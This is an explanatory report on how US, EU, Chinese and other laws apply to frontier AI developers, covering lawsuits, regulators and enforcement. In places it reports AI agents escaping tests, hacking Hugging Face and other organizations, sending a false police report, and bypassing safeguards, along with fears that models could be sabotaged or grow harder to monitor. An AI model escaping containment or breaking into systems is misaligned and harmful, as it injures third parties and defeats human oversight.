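The government's whole justification was a four-page memo. It warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government later backed away from this claim because Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's remaining argument was that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin doubted that officials believed this. The day after the designation became final, the under secretary who wrote the memo had emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

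#### Washington

Challenges under the second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic has lost so far. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

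On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

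On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably grant the request.

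The designation never stopped ordinary customers from using Claude, and even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. But Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than any likely penalty under SB 53. The Pentagon imposed the designation over a contract dispute. Officials objected in February that Anthropic restricted its model too much, but in June they objected that the company restricted it too little.

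### Writing a standard

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal days earlier, which included outside risk assessments and protection against political favoritism.

Part of the technical standard could come from the industry. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a way to score any method of getting around a model's safeguards. The score would depend on how much the method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Fable 5 bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. But the scores would affect the companies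 drafting the system, so a regulator should not simply adopt it.

BIS could also publish a standard without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests it use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to tell every developer which technical abilities require a license. That would treat competitors alike, but it would not settle whether remote access is an export. Congress could settle that, or it could create a domestic power that does not depend on exports. In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after OpenAI's agent escaped from its test, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

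The Commerce Department has shown that it can stop a frontier model within hours, faster than the FDA can usually remove a drug. But for now, developers can't look up what would make the government do it again, or what they would have to fix to get a model back on the market.

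## Which general US laws already bind AI developers?

American AI companies must obey the same laws on deception, dangerous products, copyright, securities and discrimination as other businesses. Breaking these laws can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. But most of these laws work through lawsuits after someone has suffered harm, and no court has yet stopped a company from developing a frontier model.

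### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC Act forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

The Federal Trade Commission's most powerful remedy for AI is an order to delete a model. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. It also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. A 2021 settlement required it to delete both the photos it had kept and the face recognition models. The next year, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete any models built on data that its diet app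 had collected from children without their parents' permission.

Losing a model would hurt a frontier developer far more than a fine of that size. So far, though, the FTC has used these orders on smaller systems, where it could easily link the misused data to the model.

The agency can also restrict how a company uses AI. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, because the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

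The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company disobeys. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of getting refunds for consumers through the courts. A new administration can reverse the agency's earlier orders. In December 2025 the FTC, by then led by Andrew Ferguson, set aside an order against Rytr that he had dissented from.

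The Federal Trade Commission's recent work on chatbots has consisted of investigations. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders were part of a study, which can lead to enforcement but doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. Anthropic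 has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

Deception would probably be the easier charge to prove, since the FTC could compare a company's public promises with its internal documents. But the FTC would have to show that the company didn't do what it promised, which would be harder with a developer that promised very little about safety.

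### State attorneys general

At least eleven states sued OpenAI in 2026:

| Date | State | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| June | Florida | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, and the product harmed children |
| October 14 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, in separate suits | OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and some of its agents committed computer crimes |
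| October 23 | Texas | ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children |
| November 16 | California | OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its agents |

Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the October 14 complaints share long identical passages. The complaints accuse OpenAI of encouraging suicide and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a count over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), some or all of the allegations may predate OpenAI's August launch of a version for teenagers, though the states doubt that this version is much safer.

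States can often collect penalties that the FTC can't. California's unfair competition law, for example, allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of a million misled users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with states and new safety measures for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. The agreement came almost three years after dozens of states first sued, which is a long time in AI development.

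In September, Florida sought quicker relief by asking the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The judge had not ruled on Florida's request by mid-November.

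### Is a chatbot a product?

Even a careful manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product. This rule, called strict liability, traditionally covers physical goods, not services or ideas. Someone injured by a service usually has to prove negligence, meaning the provider failed to take reasonable care.

The first major test involved Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Character Technologies argued that its app was software and therefore not a product.

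In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025), the judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The judge also refused, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

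Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such case against OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They said ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach" and had cut him off from his family (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

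Many more families have sued since, and a San Francisco court is handling the cases together so that one judge can settle the common questions. The group began with twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and had 33 by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that on December 1 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

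Developers still dispute whether product liability law covers chatbots. OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Law360). Google says product liability is a poor fit for a chatbot's changing output, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026). If the developers win, families could still sue for negligence, but the families would have to show that a company was careless.

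They must also prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is especially difficult when another person commits the violence. Three lawsuits allege that ChatGPT played a part in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responded to one that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

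### Copyright

Copying a copyrighted book without permission is illegal unless an exception applies. AI developers rely on the exception for fair use. To decide whether copying is fair use, judges weigh its purpose, the kind of work, how much of the work the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

Three federal judges reached different answers in 2025:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge ruled against a company that had used legal summaries from Westlaw, a research service, to train a competing search tool. Ross appealed.
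- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but said the authors had made the wrong arguments. He thought training would often be illegal if the authors could show that a flood of AI-written books hurt their sales.

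Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. After Judge Alsup let authors sue as a group, the company agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Copyright law sets damages of at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was willful, so a jury could in theory have awarded up to about $72 billion. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it could keep its models.

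Copyright has probably cost AI developers more than any other general law, because owners of registered works can collect damages without proving how much they lost. A parent suing over a child's suicide has to prove the loss. But copyright only protects owners, so it doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous model on books it has bought.

### Securities, discrimination and privacy

Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. The law has also made Anthropic describe its risks frankly. In a November 2026 filing for its planned stock market listing, the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations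 of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But securities law doesn't stop a company from taking such a risk once it has told investors about it.

Federal law also bans hiring discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes software that screens job applications, saying more than 100 employers had rejected him. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him argue that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the case. Mobley mainly argues that the software harms some groups, even if nobody intended it to. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such claims low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs.

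The United States has no general federal privacy law like Europe's, but some state laws are strict. Clearview AI collected billions of face photographs from the internet and sold police a search engine for them. Illinois residents can sue a company that takes their facial data without consent, and the potential damages were far more than Clearview could pay. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gives the victims a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million by one estimate. They will be paid only if Clearview makes money for its owners.

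### A lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. They asked a San Francisco court to bar the companies from further developing the most advanced models.

The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the health or comfort of a whole community.

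Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the companies. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also describes cases in which AI agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia police.

The nonprofits face several obstacles. Private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair competition law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this easier for organizations by counting staff time spent responding to a practice. Judges may also decline a case that would require them to set complicated policy in place of lawmakers or a regulator. Public nuisance claims have a mixed record. California cities and counties won $305 million from paint companies over lead in homes, but the case took 19 years. Oklahoma's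 highest court rejected a similar theory against an opioid maker in 2021.

A total freeze therefore seems unlikely. A judge might more easily justify a narrower order, such as requiring outside checks on tests like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from. No court had ruled on the suit by mid-November.

The plaintiffs say in their complaint that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". Yet they are trying to stop that development with a general business law, much as Lina Khan recommends. If they win, it will be strong evidence for her view that existing laws are enough.

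### Are these laws enough?

Khan is right that AI companies have no exemption from general law. Drugmakers, airlines and sandwich shops also face lawsuits for negligence and deception, along with approvals and inspections written for their industries, which general law alone doesn't provide.

Suing a developer is slow, because a plaintiff usually has to wait for an injury. Courts can order a company to stop before anyone is hurt, but they want strong evidence that serious harm is likely, and the developer has most of that evidence.

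Lawsuits work best when someone can identify both the victim and the cause. The victim of the Hugging Face attack knew whose agents had broken in, which made the attack well suited to a liability claim in this respect. Suing over a biological weapon would be much harder if nobody could tell which model had helped to make it. Even for AI hacking, the law has gaps, because criminal hacking laws generally require intent. Several senators from both parties want new civil and criminal liability for developers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

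Another problem with the largest accidents is that a company can't pay more in damages than it has, which economists call judgment-proofness. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so society would gain from spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the developer can lose at most $200 billion, so its expected loss is only $200 million, and on purely financial grounds it would spend no more than that to remove the risk. If an accident killed most of humanity, there might also be no court left to award damages.

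### The threat of a lawsuit

Defenders of liability reply that companies change their behavior to avoid being sued. Car insurance provides some evidence. In a study of American states from 1970 to 1998, the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated that laws limiting drivers' liability for accidents increased traffic deaths by about 6%, apparently because drivers took less care.

AI companies have also changed their products after lawsuits. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while several families were suing it. These changes, and OpenAI's pause in training in September, all followed an accident or a death. Bad publicity and pressure from regulators probably contributed to the product changes, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits did. The reason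 for the pause is even less clear, since OpenAI was dealing with a security crisis as well as Florida's request.

### Insurers as regulators

Insurance could make companies act earlier. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company that won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers reduce harm overall only if their supervision prevents more harm than the moral hazard causes.

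Insurers have sometimes helped improve safety. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions were common, employed engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. In the 1980s American anesthesiologists studied malpractice insurers' files to find out why patients were dying, then adopted new monitoring standards. Some insurers charged less to doctors who used the recommended equipment.

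Cybersecurity has been more disappointing. For years many insurers competed for customers by asking easy questions and charging low prices. After ransomware attacks caused large losses around 2020, they began to require basic protections, such as a second login step. Critics point out that some insurers encourage customers to hide information or tick boxes to avoid liability.

Trout expects insurance to be most useful for rare catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers can leave if a product is bad, but they have less reason to care about harm to strangers, and executives tend to underestimate disasters they have never seen. He recommends a law requiring the leading AI developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from one specialized insurer that they own together, and he acknowledges that this arrangement is unlikely to develop without government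 intervention. A company could not satisfy the requirement by setting up its own insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but it did not fund his research.

So far many insurers are avoiding the risk. In January 2026 an organization that writes standard policies for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had coverage of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors, and tiny compared with the trillion-dollar accidents that worry safety campaigners.

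An insurer responsible for only the first $10 billion of losses from a catastrophe would still have good reason to examine a model before its release. But developers don't have to buy that coverage, and insurers can refuse to sell it if they doubt they can price the risk.

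## What do the European Union, China and other governments require?

The European Union has binding safety rules for frontier models, and it can fine a developer that refuses to withdraw a dangerous one. China comes closest to requiring approval before release, though its tests mostly cover what a chatbot may say. South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom require much less of developers. None of the five requires permission to train a model.

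### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is applying it in stages. Since August 2, 2025, it has covered developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says this includes developers based outside the EU if they put their models on the EU market. Its guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video.

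Each developer must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request
- tell companies that build on the model what they need to know about its abilities and limits
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training

Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open license are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The data center with 100,000 H100 chips would reach the EU's threshold in three days, compared with a month for California's. The EU sets no minimum revenue for these duties, so a small company could face all of them.

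A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can add a smaller model to the list, for example after an alert from its Scientific Panel, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The panel has 60 independent members, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

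A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their training runs in advance, the notice can be due before training ends. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware from attackers.

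### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do any of this. In July 2025, independent experts appointed by the Commission finished a voluntary Code of Practice that provides the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter resembles California's SB 53, with more detail. A company writes a framework covering at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It normally sends the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release, and uses outside evaluators unless it can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or can't find qualified ones. The code also sets deadlines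 for first reports of serious incidents:

| Incident involving the model | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the AI Office how it does so.

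The European system is stricter than California's because the AI Office receives the model report, but the company doesn't need the office's approval before it launches the model.

### What the AI Office can do

The duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to take these steps:

1. Demand documents and information from a developer.
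2. Evaluate the model itself, with access through an online connection or to the source code, if the documents aren't enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Require the developer to reduce a risk.
4. Call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

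A developer with revenue of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of €1.5 billion, far more than under SB 53. Another regulation, in force since August 10, sets out how the Commission gets access to a model and chooses outside experts, and how a company can answer preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that, days before enforcement began, the office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 people across the office worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the advocacy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models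 by 2030.

The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may turn to its formal powers when those are not enough. Starting with discussions is a sensible way to learn about a new technology, but with 36 evaluators, the office may also have little alternative.

### The first enforcement cases

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24 and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions. Mätzler represents AI developers and had found the office very cooperative until then. More than 30 companies received the requests, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

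OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and broken into three organizations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

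Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Officials asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments they can't break out of. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

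*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a fine or the withdrawal of a model under these powers.

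#### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies have a good defense because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a question of whether the Act covers models that escape.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, such as trying a hiring tool on actual applicants. It would be difficult to apply the phrase to an agent that breaks into a real company after an accidental escape.

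The Commission may have more success examining the companies' duties for models they already sell. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. For example, if a released model and an experimental one shared weak security, the company's plan for the released model may also have been inadequate. This argument would still leave a gap for a developer that keeps its most dangerous model entirely to itself.

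Stuart Russell and other signers of an open letter told EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, Uuk reports. They want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results. The notification rule is one example, since a company that underestimates its compute may never tell the AI Office that its model exists.

### What the 2026 amendment delayed

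Most of the AI Act covers uses of AI, and the strictest rules apply to "high-risk" ones. These include software that ranks job applicants, decides who gets a loan or helps to run a power grid, as well as AI safety parts in products such as medical devices. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep records and let people oversee the results. In most cases developers can assess their own compliance, but an independent body must examine some systems before they go on sale, which is the closest European AI law comes to drug approval.

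Those rules were due to start in August 2026. But the technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies meant to check compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, therefore changed the dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
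| Parts of regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

A system already on sale when the rules start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so a company may have a reason to launch early. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The amendment also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

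Other parts of the amendment are stricter. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a general image generator if such images are foreseeable and its developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

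The amendment also put the AI Office in charge of most products that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. For these products, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company resists, they can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of €50 billion, that could be about €7 million a day. These inspections resemble a health inspector's visit more than anything in SB 53 does. But they concern the rules for products, such as banned uses and labels. OpenAI and Anthropic also do most of their research in California, where European inspectors can't enter.

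According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models or the Act's older bans, which cover practices such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. Transparency rules also started on schedule on August 2, 2026. Developers must make clear that their chatbots are machines and put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video. Developers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks.

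The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and new Product Liability Directive apply to AI software as well.

### ChatGPT and Italian privacy law

Before the AI Act, European regulators used privacy law against AI developers. The General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data at every stage, including training, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks and restored it after adding an age check and a form for people who didn't want their data used for training.

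In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a proper legal basis, had failed to report a data breach and had not adequately verified users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

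The emergency order therefore achieved more than the fine, and more than most general American laws have so far. It stopped a chatbot nationwide within days, before anyone had proved an injury in court. But a privacy regulator can only act on personal data, so it could not have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model that helps hackers if the company had handled everyone's data correctly.

### Filing a chatbot in China

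In March 2023 the Chinese company Baidu presented Ernie Bot, a rival to ChatGPT. It did not open the chatbot to the general public until August 31, after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, cleared it. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services had taken effect two weeks earlier. They require any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and submit a filing. In practice, officials apply this requirement to most public chatbots.

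The process works roughly like this:

1. The company tests the model against a published standard, either by itself or with an outside laboratory.
2. It sends the CAC's provincial office the results, along with its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the file and try out the model.
4. They pass the application to the national CAC, which can ask for changes.
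5. If the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name, and the company must display the model's name and filing number.

The process can take months. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials had visited one company's offices to test its model, which failed the first time, and that the company had to guess why.

#### What the tests measure

The CAC's technical committee published a standard in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity; discrimination; commercial wrongdoing; violations of people's rights, such as privacy; and inaccurate answers in services where accuracy is especially important.

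The company must check its training data as well as its model. If more than 5% of a sample from one source contains illegal or harmful material, the company can't use that source. To test the finished model, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. These are the main tests:

| Test | Minimum number of questions | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to questions drawn from the bank | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
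| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test keeps a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. It must include questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so the model has to discuss them acceptably.

A model could give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass the first test. But companies also filter what users type and what the model answers, and they must keep updating their keywords and questions after launch.

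#### Filed services and enforcement

By the end of 2025, the CAC and its local offices had accepted filings for 748 generative AI services. Another 435 apps and features had gone through a simpler registration because they used a model that someone else had already filed. The CAC doesn't publish how many applications it rejects or how many companies give up, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate like the FDA's.

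Officials can order a service to stop, and they act against services that have not been filed. The CAC reported taking action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and software agents, in the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025.

China's labeling rules have applied since September 1, 2025. Companies must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people. They must also embed hidden information about the content's origin in the file. Social media platforms must look for this information and warn users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. A company can leave off the visible label if a user asks, but it must explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months.

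#### Is this approval before release?

In China, a company can't lawfully offer a public chatbot that needs a filing until officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) have examined the evidence and accepted the filing. This is approval before release, as the term is used for drugs, although Chinese law calls the procedure a filing, which is a weaker term than a license.

The dangers it covers are very different from those that worry Bengio and Tegmark. Under the 2024 standard's general remarks, companies should pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make malware and biological weapons. But none of the standard's 31 listed risks specifically covers those abilities, and its pass marks don't measure them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses such risks in more detail, but it is voluntary.

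So a Chinese developer may need months to prove that its chatbot discusses history acceptably, but doesn't have to prove that the chatbot can't help someone attack a hospital's computers. The system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before launch without stopping its industry. We can't infer from it how long serious tests for weapons or loss of control would take, because those tests would be much harder to design.

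The Measures also exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally without a filing. If it later offers the model to the public, it must show that the training data met the rules.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Developers have additional duties if a system took at least 10^26 operations to train and meets further criteria for how advanced and risky it is. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to handle accidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

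The act also covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Companies must have a risk management plan, human oversight and, where technically possible, a way to explain the system's decisions. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry can investigate companies and order them to fix violations. A frontier developer could easily afford the fine, so the act depends on companies wanting a good relationship with the ministry.

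### Japan

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025 and fully in force since that September, mainly promotes the technology. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister to write a national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, but the law contains no penalties.

Japan's government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then advise companies. In January 2026 it asked X to do more to stop Grok from producing sexual images of real people. If a company ignores such a request, officials have to use other laws, such as those on privacy, copyright or defamation. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes voluntary guidance for developers on testing models.

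### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom relies on existing regulators to oversee AI. In a 2023 policy paper, the government gave them five principles to apply within their own fields, including safety, transparency and fairness. The medicines regulator handles AI in medical devices, for example, and the privacy regulator handles personal data. Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and online safety, opened an investigation of X over the chatbot Grok in January 2026. Under the Online Safety Act, which covers harmful content, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

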